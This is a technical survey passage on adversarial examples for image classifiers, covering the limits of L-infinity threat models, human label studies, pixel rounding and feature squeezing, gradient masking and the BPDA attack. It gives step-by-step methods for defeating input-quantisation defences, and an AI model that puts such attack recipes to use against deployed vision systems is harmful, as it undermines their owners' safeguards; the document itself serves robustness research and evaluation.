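The experiment began with 100 MNIST digits. For each one, a program found the digit of another class that most closely matched it after slight rotations and shifts, then used that digit as a guide for changing the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

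| How the digits were altered | Label changed at ε = 0.3 | Label changed at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By the program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Arithmetic helps explain the jump in the last row. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.7 and draw a false one at 0.3 on the black background. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the real and false strokes look nearly alike.

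Robust models did worse on these images than ordinary ones. Where the label had changed at ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Another model, mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate at ε = 0.4, agreed with people on 63% of the program's images at that budget and on 12% of those made by hand. The proof is valid, but it only guarantees that the model's output won't change, and on these images the original output is wrong.

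Choosing a better ε does not remove the problem. Suppose the nearest image of a different class lies at distance d from x, and some harmless alteration of x lies further away. A model that is robust only up to a budget below d may misclassify the harmless alteration, while one that is robust beyond d must misclassify the image whose class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this conflict would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because one could then label every image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

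The best evidence for photographs is the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues. AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked versions. The researchers called an attacked image valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence.

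By this rule 727 images were invalid, which is 7.3% of the test set and 28% of the network's failures. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 failures were on images that still showed their original class, so most of the gap to perfect accuracy comes from mistakes on valid images.

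This estimate is rough because it comes from three raters at one laboratory. The estimate of 90% also assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, so a search aimed at people might find more label changes in the same balls. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that perturbations computed on robust networks mislead people more easily, so invalid images may become more common as defences improve. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar class changes at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 as a preliminary observation, but gives no rate.

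### Harmless changes outside the ball

Many changes that preserve the label exceed any customary budget. Take a row of pixels with a sharp edge, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and shift it one pixel to the right. It becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The fourth value has changed from 1 to 0, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times 8/255. For any one-pixel shift, leaving aside the border, the distance is

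‖δ‖∞ = max |xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁|,

the largest difference between neighbouring values along the direction of the shift. A soft edge between 90 and 150 on the 8-bit scale still gives 60/255.

The other norms have the same problem. If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift changes 32 × 3 = 96 values by 1, so its L2 length is √96 ≈ 9.8, compared with the usual limit of 0.5. Such edits are about as small as an ordinary attack when measured perceptually. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.067 for perturbations at 8/255 and 0.074 for a two-pixel crop followed by resizing.

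Robustness inside the L-infinity ball gives little protection against shifts and rotations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of shifts up to three pixels and rotations up to 30° on each image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Worst shift | Worst shift and rotation |
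|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 89.80% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.65% | 34.13% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 66.17% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.21% | 59.02% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts. A rotation of 30° is easy to see, but it rarely changes what a picture shows. An attacker can find damaging shifts and rotations without gradients. Choosing the worst of ten random combinations reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.13%. This weakness needs its own defence. Training on randomly shifted and rotated images raised the network's accuracy against a full search of shifts and rotations to 58.90%.

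Large modern encoders are still sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested whether a model matches an image to the same nearest neighbour in a collection after a one-pixel shift. When an adversary chose the shift, the large image encoder DINOv2 did so for less than 63% of images. The test is strict, because a different neighbour may show the same kind of object.

### Whether an error inside the ball is a defect

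If people still see a frog in a perturbed image but the model outputs "ship", the model is wrong. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the best-known critique of the L-infinity model and its relatives, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) agree that such errors are worth removing but dispute how much other accuracy a defender should give up to remove them. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier.

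The trade depends on how often attacks occur. If a share a of all images comes from an attacker who keeps to the budget, a model with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r has an overall accuracy of

(1 − a)c + ar.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network listed by Croce and colleagues classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network from 2017 scores 87.14% and 44.04%, so it makes fewer errors overall only if the share of images attacked exceeds 7.64/(7.64 + 44.04), or about 15%, where 7.64 is the difference in clean accuracy. For the 2024 record holder, with 93.68% and 73.71%, the threshold is about 1.5%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious.

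Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagrees with part of it. In his view, security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Adversarial perturbations can cause such errors even if the perturbed images are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

### Real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences, including the one that introduced thermometer encoding. Nearly all the papers assumed an attacker who receives a random test image and may change it only within a small norm limit. The survey found no convincing real case in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can detect.

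Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Paper ballots come closer to requiring a small perturbation, because officials can inspect them, but even there an attacker only has to avoid suspicion.

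Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with perturbations of unlimited size. One attack changed only the background, beyond the digit's immediate surroundings, and reduced accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within six attempts, without access to the weights. People could still read the digits. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only up to 0.3 in L-infinity, so these attacks do not refute their claim, but they show how little it covers.

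### Other norms and unseen attacks

Part of the limitation follows from geometry. For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂,

as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes, where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of all absolute changes. A model with perfect robustness at 8/255 in L-infinity is therefore certain to resist L2 and L1 perturbations only up to the same number, 0.031. The usual L2 limit of 0.5 is 16 times as large, and L1 tests on CIFAR-10 use limits such as 12, which is over 380 times as large. Any robustness at those sizes has to come from the way the network generalises.

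Some robustness to L-infinity attacks carries over to other norms, but much is lost. *Auto-ART* tested ten models from RobustBench under several norms. Their average robust accuracy across norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under L-infinity alone, and under the worst norm it was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks were the most damaging to models trained for L-infinity. The size of such drops depends on the budget chosen for each norm.

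Training against several norms at once helps only moderately. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under all three types of attack (L1, L2 and L-infinity). On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, its method reached 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before classification. One version of *AMRM-Pure* (2026), tuned only on L-infinity attacks, kept 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks with a limit of 12, and 73.57% under L2 attacks with a limit of 1. These figures are self-reported, and a stronger attack could lower them.

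Defending against a known list of norms is also easier than defending against unforeseen attacks, a distinction that *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) makes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built four new attacks for ImageNet and found that the defences of the time offered little robustness to attacks absent from their training.

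### Why the narrow test is still useful

An attacker who may make any label-preserving change to an image can also make those within the L-infinity ball, so with the same knowledge of the model, this attacker does at least as well as one confined to label-preserving images in the ball. A defence that fails on those images is therefore not robust to the less restricted attacker either, but passing shows robustness only within the ball. Many defences lacked even that robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their designers had reported.

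The L-infinity ball is also exactly defined, which makes testing mistakes easier to catch. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a network with 0% robust accuracy at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack at 255/255 must have missed some adversarial examples. Nobody has a formula for "any change that preserves the content", so no comparable check exists for robustness to all such changes.

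According to Gilmer and colleagues, the paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions were trained directly on the measure used to test them, and they did not seem to carry over.

A robust accuracy figure therefore applies to one norm, one ε and one dataset. Mądry and colleagues used the same training method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the MNIST network was much more robust even though its attack budget was larger. The ranking of models can also change with the threat model. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) restricted ImageNet attacks at 16/255 to perturbations meant to leave the class intact. Every model's robust accuracy rose, and one vision transformer, XCiT-L12, did better than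 its L-infinity ranking suggested.

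## Rounding pixel values: which perturbations vanish and which grow

Quantisation rounds every pixel value before the network receives it. It is meant to reduce the number of images the attacker can choose from, which is roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ in a CIFAR-10 ball at 8/255. Rounding makes many of these images identical, so the number of distinct images falls enormously. Small perturbations can vanish altogether, but those that remain after rounding become larger, and on average the two effects cancel.

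### How the rounding works

Quantisation with k levels replaces a pixel value x, on the 0 to 1 scale, with

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write the rule in this form. It moves each value to the nearest of k evenly spaced levels, which are Δ = 1/(k − 1) apart. The boundary between two neighbouring levels lies halfway between them.

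With k = 8, the gap Δ is 1/7, or about 36/255. On the 8-bit scale the levels are roughly 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. What an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can achieve depends on where a value starts:

| Original value | Value after rounding | Attacker's range | Possible values after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | 102 to 118 | 109 |
| 95 | 109 | 87 to 103 | 73 or 109 |
| 128 | 146 | 120 to 136 | 109 or 146 |

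Rounding removes any change the attacker can make to the value of 110. The value of 95 has to fall by four steps to cross a rounding boundary, and the network then receives a drop of 36. The value of 128 has to fall by only one step to produce the same drop.

Rounding also alters clean images. With eight levels, it can move a value by up to 18/255, more than twice the attacker's budget. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) compares this rounding error to faint noise whose pattern depends on the local brightness, so it resembles an adversarial perturbation more closely than random noise does. The paper's method adds random noise before rounding to soften the jumps at the boundaries.

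### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi made rounding well known as a defence in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They argued that image formats distinguish far more pixel values than anyone needs to recognise an object, and that the extra values give an attacker more opportunities to construct adversarial examples. People can recognise the objects in most black-and-white pictures, and can hardly tell a photograph with 16 levels per colour from the original.

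Xu and colleagues called removing such detail "feature squeezing" and tried two kinds. One reduces the bit depth by rounding each pixel value to one of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 levels (1 to 5 bits). The other smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood. Neither changes the network, and both take very little computation.

They tested each kind on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The attacker knew the network but not that the defender would squeeze its input. Three of the attacks used the L-infinity norm: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and CW∞. BIM resembles PGD but starts from the original image. CW∞, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.

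The perturbations reached about 0.3 on MNIST but at most about 4/255 on the photographs. The CW∞ column gives results for one choice of wrong label, the next class in the list.

| Dataset | Levels | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | CW∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 | 99.43% | 54% | 9% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 99.33% | 92% | 87% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 94.84% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 94.55% | 17% | 13% | 12% |
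| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 93.11% | 21% | 29% | 69% |
| ImageNet | 256 | 69.70% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 32 | 69.40% | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| ImageNet | 16 | 68.00% | 5% | 4% | 66% |

On MNIST, rounding pixels to black or white undid most of the damage and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. It also combined well with adversarial training. Under PGD at ε = 0.4, accuracy was 14.84% for a network trained at ε = 0.3 with Mądry and colleagues' method, 87.60% for an ordinary network with rounding, and 94.21% for the adversarially trained network with rounding.

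The results for photographs depended heavily on the attack. Rounding to 16 levels restored most of the accuracy under CW∞, which takes the most computation of the three attacks, but very little under FGSM, which takes the least. Xu and colleagues found this surprising and suspected the reason was that the older attacks made larger perturbations. FGSM did, but BIM's largest change on CIFAR-10 was 0.008, compared with 0.012 for CW∞.

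They did not consider rounding good enough as a defence for photographs on its own, and used it to detect attacks instead. Their detector runs the network twice, on the image as received and on the squeezed image, and adds up the differences between the two lists of class probabilities:

score = ‖g(x) − g(T(x))‖₁.

If the network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "ship" and 0.1 for "frog", and rounding the pixel values changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is the sum of the two changes, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold, which the defender sets so that at most 5% of ordinary training images are rejected. If there are several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score.

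The best combinations caught 98.15% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. They wrongly rejected 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33% of the ordinary images. Rounding contributed little on CIFAR-10, where the best detector based on rounding alone caught 44.6% and the median filter alone caught 83.6%. The combined detector found only 20.8% of the FGSM examples there.

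Almost all of these figures assume an attacker who ignores the defence, and attacks that take the rounding into account do far better on photographs. Xu and colleagues themselves described an image that defeats rounding to two levels. If every value is either 0.49 or 0.51, people see plain grey, but rounding turns the difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1, and the network receives the attacker's black-and-white picture. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a companion paper, cautions that success against complicated attacks does not rule out the existence of effective ones.

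### How many images remain

Xu and colleagues attributed the effect of squeezing to the smaller search space it leaves the attacker. That space is easy to count for a given number of levels. The calculations below are original arithmetic, not published results, and assume that an image's pixel values are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1.

With eight levels there are seven boundaries. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can push a value across a boundary if it starts within 8/255 of it on either side. The share of such values is

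7 × 16/255 ≈ 44%.

No value can reach two boundaries, because they are 36/255 apart. Each of these values therefore has two possible results after rounding, and every other value has one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, of which about 1,349 can cross, so the network can receive

2¹³⁴⁹ ≈ 10⁴⁰⁶

different images instead of 10³⁷⁸⁰. With four levels the gap grows to 85/255, only 19% of the values can cross one of the three boundaries, and about 10¹⁷⁴ images remain.

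The count gives every image the same weight, but FGSM and PGD choose perturbations within the ball to raise the loss. Their effect depends on how far the rounded values can move in the direction that raises it.

### Why the average effect stays the same

Suppose the attacker pushes a value by ε in the harmful direction. It crosses a boundary only if one lies within ε on that side, which under the same assumption has probability ε/Δ. For eight levels this is 8/36.4, or 22%. A value that crosses moves by the whole gap Δ, and one that does not cross does not move at all. The average movement is

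(ε/Δ) × Δ + (1 − ε/Δ) × 0 = ε.

This holds for any number of levels as long as ε is at most half the gap between them. Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones, but the average change across all pixels is still ε.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the average shift in the score is therefore ε‖w‖₁, the same as the largest possible shift without rounding. Without rounding, an attacker could shift the score of the earlier classifier, which has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, by 0.96 at 8/255. With eight levels, only about 675 values cross a boundary, but each shifts the score by 0.01 × 1/7 ≈ 0.0014, so the total is again 0.96.

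The shift now depends on how many values happen to lie near a boundary. Its standard deviation is

√(ε(Δ − ε)) · ‖w‖₂,

which for equal weights and eight levels is only 3.4% of the average. The score of a typical image thus shifts by between 0.93 and 1.00. An image with a score of 0.5 is misclassified with or without the rounding.

The rounding error in the original image hardly changes this result. Its root-mean-square size is 10.5/255 per value, more than the attacker's budget, but it has no preferred direction, so most of it cancels. It typically moves the score by about 0.02.

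The table below compares the counts with the average movement for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The first row is for an ordinary 8-bit image whose pixel values are away from the ends of the range.

| Levels | Gap Δ | Values that can cross a boundary | Distinct images | Average harmful movement per value | Spread of the score shift, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1/255 | 100% | about 10³⁷⁸⁰ | 8/255 | None |
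| 16 | 17/255 | 94% | about 10⁸⁷⁰ | 8/255 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 36.4/255 | 44% | about 10⁴⁰⁶ | 8/255 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 85/255 | 19% | about 10¹⁷⁴ | 8/255 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 255/255 | 6% | about 10⁵⁸ | 8/255 | 10% |

Between the first and last rows, the number of distinct images falls by a factor of more than 10³⁷⁰⁰, but the average movement does not change.

An attacker who knows the rounding boundaries can achieve the same shift with a smaller perturbation. With eight levels, 78% of values would not cross a boundary, so the attacker can leave them unchanged. The others need to move only as far as the boundary, which takes half the budget on average. This reduces the L2 length of the perturbation from 1.74 to roughly 0.5, about the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. For this linear classifier, rounding therefore gives no protection against L-infinity attacks and makes L2 attacks easier.

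The result assumes that pixel values don't cluster. If most of them lie far from every rounding boundary, the perturbation can push hardly any across, so rounding removes nearly all of it. MNIST with two levels comes close to this, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white and the only boundary is at 0.5. If the values cluster near a boundary, rounding amplifies the perturbation.

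Photographs lie somewhere in between. A clear sky may contain thousands of nearly equal values, which cross a boundary together or not at all, so the shift will vary more between photographs than the table suggests.

A linear approximation may also be inaccurate for deep networks, because with eight levels, pixel values that cross a rounding threshold jump by 36/255. The calculation therefore cannot predict the accuracy of a real network, but it does explain why having fewer possible images is not evidence of robustness.

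This may also explain why feature squeezing did so little against FGSM on photographs. FGSM uses the full budget at every value, as the calculation assumes. CW∞ keeps shrinking its perturbation while the attack still works, so the random disturbance from rounding is more likely to undo it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Xu and colleagues set their attacks to produce confident errors, which should leave some margin against rounding.

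### Ordinary image files also round

An 8-bit image file already quantises pixel values to 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart. An adversarial perturbation computed with real numbers must therefore survive rounding if it is to fool the network once the image is saved. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes real adversarial examples, which fool the network as real numbers, from integer adversarial examples, which still fool it after conversion to whole pixel values.

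Pixel values are not spread evenly between the boundaries in this case. The original image came from a file, so each of its values lies exactly on a level, as far as possible from the boundaries on either side. Any change smaller than half a step vanishes. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, work out what this does to FGSM:

| FGSM budget, in 8-bit steps | Change after rounding | Effect |
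|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | The perturbation vanishes |
| 0.6 | 1 | It grows by two thirds |
| 1.4 | 1 | It shrinks by more than a quarter |
| 8 | 8 | No effect |

Attacks that minimise the L2 length spread their changes unevenly across pixels. Bonnet and colleagues modelled such a perturbation as a random direction in an image of 299 × 299 pixels. On average, rounding shrank the perturbation if its root-mean-square size was below about 0.28 of a rounding step, and enlarged it above that. An undefended network can be so vulnerable that the perturbation that fools it is tiny, and rounding partly destroys it. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), by the same researchers, gives ResNet-18 as an example.

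Researchers knew about the rounding problem early on. Carlini and Wagner introduced the CW attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They optimised their adversarial images using real-valued pixels, then rounded each value to the nearest whole number. Rounding slightly weakened the attack. If necessary, they repaired the result with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, which never failed. All their reported success rates are for rounded images. Xu and colleagues also converted their adversarial images to 8 bits before testing, so the gains in their table come only from the coarser rounding.

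Many later attacks did not take this precaution. Bu and colleagues tested 20 publicly available attack tools, and 14 of them succeeded less often once the images had whole pixel values. For eight tools the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases it fell from 100% to about 10%. Changing the settings completely solved the problem for only one of the 14, FGSM, which just needs a budget of a whole number of steps. Three others improved, but with slower attacks or more visible perturbations.

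Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences in 2019. In 88% of them, the attack produced real-valued pixels that an 8-bit image cannot store. They remark that a defender could stop most such attacks just by checking whether the input's pixel values are whole numbers.

The organisers of a 2017 competition on attacks and defences explicitly allowed real-valued inputs, arguing that an attacker might upload a file designed to be misread. Bonnet and colleagues reply that such a file would attack the software that opens images, not the classifier. An attacker who could insert any number would also have no reason to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

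The simplest way to get a perturbation through 8-bit rounding is to change pixel values only by whole numbers. The basic iterative method, introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), changes every pixel value by exactly 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at each step, so every intermediate result is a valid 8-bit image. With a budget of 8, it takes ten steps. PGD usually starts from a random real-valued point, so its intermediate results are not usually valid 8-bit images. But if its budget is a whole number on the same scale, rounding to the nearest value keeps the result within that budget.

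A more flexible method lets the attacker choose the direction of rounding. Suppose an attack produces a value of 100.4. Ordinary rounding gives 100, but if a higher value raises the loss, the attacker can store 101 instead. With two options for each of n values there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so Bonnet and colleagues use the gradient to avoid searching them all:

1. Estimate from the gradient how much each option for each value would help or harm the attack.
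2. Add the cost of that option, measured by how easily it could be detected, and weight the two terms by a number λ.
3. Choose the better option for every value separately.
4. Run the real network on the result. If the attack still works, lower λ to make the perturbation harder to detect, and otherwise raise it.

Step 3 is fast because the linear estimate treats the effects of the values as independent. Step 4 checks the result on the real network because that estimate may be wrong. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to decide how to round each value when the attacker saves an image. An attack can instead include rounding in its own loop. DDN, for example, rounds its image after every step, so it produces whole pixel values directly.

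At the usual budget of 8/255, storing images in 8 bits is a minor obstacle, because the attacker can change each pixel value by up to eight whole steps. Rounding matters most for attacks that seek the smallest possible perturbation. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) observes that these perturbations have become so small that rounding affects them strongly. Attacks that ignored the 256 levels of image files often failed, but the same attacks worked once their designers took the levels into account. This experience is also relevant to coarser rounding.

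### Bit-depth reduction as a baseline

Researchers still use bit-depth reduction as a simple baseline for new defences. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a filter modelled on the retina, using three common network types. With bit-depth reduction or JPEG compression, accuracy fell to about 20% under FGSM and about 10% under PGD. Adversarial training did better than either, and accuracy with the retinal filter was between 43.61% and 68.41% under PGD.

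A stronger attack could only lower the result for bit-depth reduction, so the comparison shows that rounding is weak, but it is weaker evidence that the new filter is strong. Yue and colleagues report that the filter's advantage disappears if gradients can pass through it during training, which leaves open how well it would withstand an attacker who computes gradients through an approximation of it. Beating bit-depth reduction is an easy test, and a new method also needs to be tested against an attack designed for its own preprocessing before anyone can call it robust.

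## Gradient masking: missing gradients and missing adversarial examples

An attack on a defended network can fail either because the ball around the image contains no adversarial example, so the network is robust on that image, or because the ball does contain some and the attack missed them. Gradient masking is a frequent cause of such misses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) takes the term from earlier work and uses it for a defence that has no useful gradients for generating adversarial examples.

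Rounding masks gradients completely. The rounding function T(x) is a staircase, flat between boundaries with a jump at each one, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel value is the gradient with respect to the rounded value times the derivative of T, so it is also zero. FGSM and PGD therefore do not change the pixel value.

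### A classifier with one pixel

A made-up classifier for images with a single pixel shows how this can hide an error. It rounds the pixel value x to eight levels and then computes the probability that the pixel is "light":

u = T(x), p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(u − 0.5))).

The classifier outputs "light" if p is above one half and "dark" otherwise. Suppose a pixel has the 8-bit value 134 and the correct label "light". A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker choose any value from 126 to 142. In this range, values above the rounding boundary at 127.5 become 146, for which p is 0.67, and values below it become 109, for which p is 0.33. The ball therefore contains two adversarial 8-bit images, 126 and 127.

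PGD without a random start computes a slope of zero at 134 and stays there, however many steps it takes. A random start would land below the boundary in about 9% of runs. This helps only because there is a single pixel. With thousands of pixels, random changes mostly cancel, as in the earlier coin-toss calculation.

With a smaller budget of 6/255, the attacker can choose any value from 128 to 140. All of these become 146, so the classifier is robust on this image. The slope is still zero, and PGD fails in exactly the same way at both budgets, so its failure is not evidence of robustness.

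### Backward pass differentiable approximation

A program that attacks a network works in two passes. The forward pass computes the output and the loss, and the backward pass computes the slopes, layer by layer, from the loss back to the pixels. Athalye and colleagues observed that the attacker needs the real rounding step only in the forward pass. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works as follows:

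1. Run the real model forwards, rounding included, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the slopes backwards through the network as far as the rounding step.
3. At that step, use the derivative of a smooth stand-in g(x) that roughly equals T(x).
4. Take a PGD step with the resulting slopes and return to the ball.
5. Test the new image on the real model, and repeat if it fails.

The simplest stand-in is the identity, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. It is a reasonable choice because rounding returns a value close to the one it receives. The attacker then uses

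∇ₓ L(T(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(u), evaluated at u = T(x).

This means computing the gradient at the rounded image and applying it to the unrounded one. Athalye and colleagues point out that this special case is the straight-through estimator, an older method of estimating gradients in networks with discrete steps.

With steps of 2/255, BPDA finds the error in the one-pixel example after four steps:

| Step | Pixel value | After rounding | Loss | True slope | Slope with the identity |
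|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 146 | 0.40 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 1 | 132 | 146 | 0.40 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 130 | 146 | 0.40 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 128 | 146 | 0.40 | 0 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 126 | 109 | 1.11 | 0 | −6.7 |

The first three steps don't change the loss. The attack keeps darkening the pixel anyway, because the network that follows the rounding step would give a higher loss for a darker pixel.

The slopes that BPDA computes are not exact, but an attack within the L-infinity ball can tolerate many errors. Suppose the best guide to the loss would be the slopes gᵢ, and the attacker has only estimates hᵢ. A step of size α in the direction of the estimated signs changes the loss by about

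α Σ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ),

which is α times the total size of the slopes with the right sign minus the total size of those with the wrong sign. If the signs are right for pixel values that carry 70% of the total slope, the step still has 70 − 30 = 40% of the effect of a perfect one. The attacker makes up for the rest with more steps, and Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more of them. For rounding, the identity is also right on average, because evenly spread values still move by ε on average.

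Inaccurate gradients cannot make an attack look more successful than it is, because the forward pass runs the real model. Using the stand-in on both passes would mean attacking a different model. When Athalye and colleagues tried this on two defences, the attack was many times less effective on one and completely ineffective on the other.

### A closer stand-in for rounding

Chen and colleagues used a smooth function that follows the staircase more closely. It is an average of all the levels c₁, …, cₖ, weighted by how near each one is to the pixel value:

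g(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|), where cₜ = (t − 1)/(k − 1).

A large α gives nearly all the weight to the nearest level, and g(x) approaches T(x) as α grows. Chen and colleagues set α to 10 for MNIST and to 0.1 for photographs, probably with pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale.

For two levels and α = 10, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). Its slope is 5 at the boundary but only 0.007 at a pixel value of 0.1. The identity has the same slope at both values, but an attacker can see from the weighted average that only the pixel near the boundary is easy to change.

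In principle, this extra information makes no difference to PGD with an L-infinity budget, because PGD uses only the signs of the slopes. The weighted average always rises with x, so its slope is positive, and multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign. PGD therefore takes the same step with either stand-in. The closer stand-in can help attacks that also use the size of the slopes, such as those that minimise the L2 length of the perturbation.

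Chen and colleagues then attacked rounding at fixed L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10 they used 40 steps, with a budget of 2/255 for an ordinary network and 8/255 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet they used a budget of 1/255 with one step and 4/255 with ten steps. Rounding did not substantially improve robustness on either dataset, or on a dataset of German traffic signs at 8/255. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and 100 steps, rounding to two levels still helped both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network.

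### Attacks on feature squeezing

The first attack tailored to feature squeezing came before BPDA. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would fool the network without rounding, and checked after every step of the search whether the rounded image fooled the real classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. The attack succeeds only if the search happens to pass through an image that is still adversarial after rounding, which He and colleagues say is not guaranteed.

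The attack on the combined detector computed gradients through two copies of the network, one given the plain image and the other the smoothed image. It left the copy given the rounded image out of the gradients but included it in the detection score. The attack succeeded on every image in all the settings below, which used up to 100 test images per dataset.

| Defence | MNIST: average L2 size | CIFAR-10: average L2 size |
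|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (2 levels on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the attack's images as less suspicious than the originals, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225.

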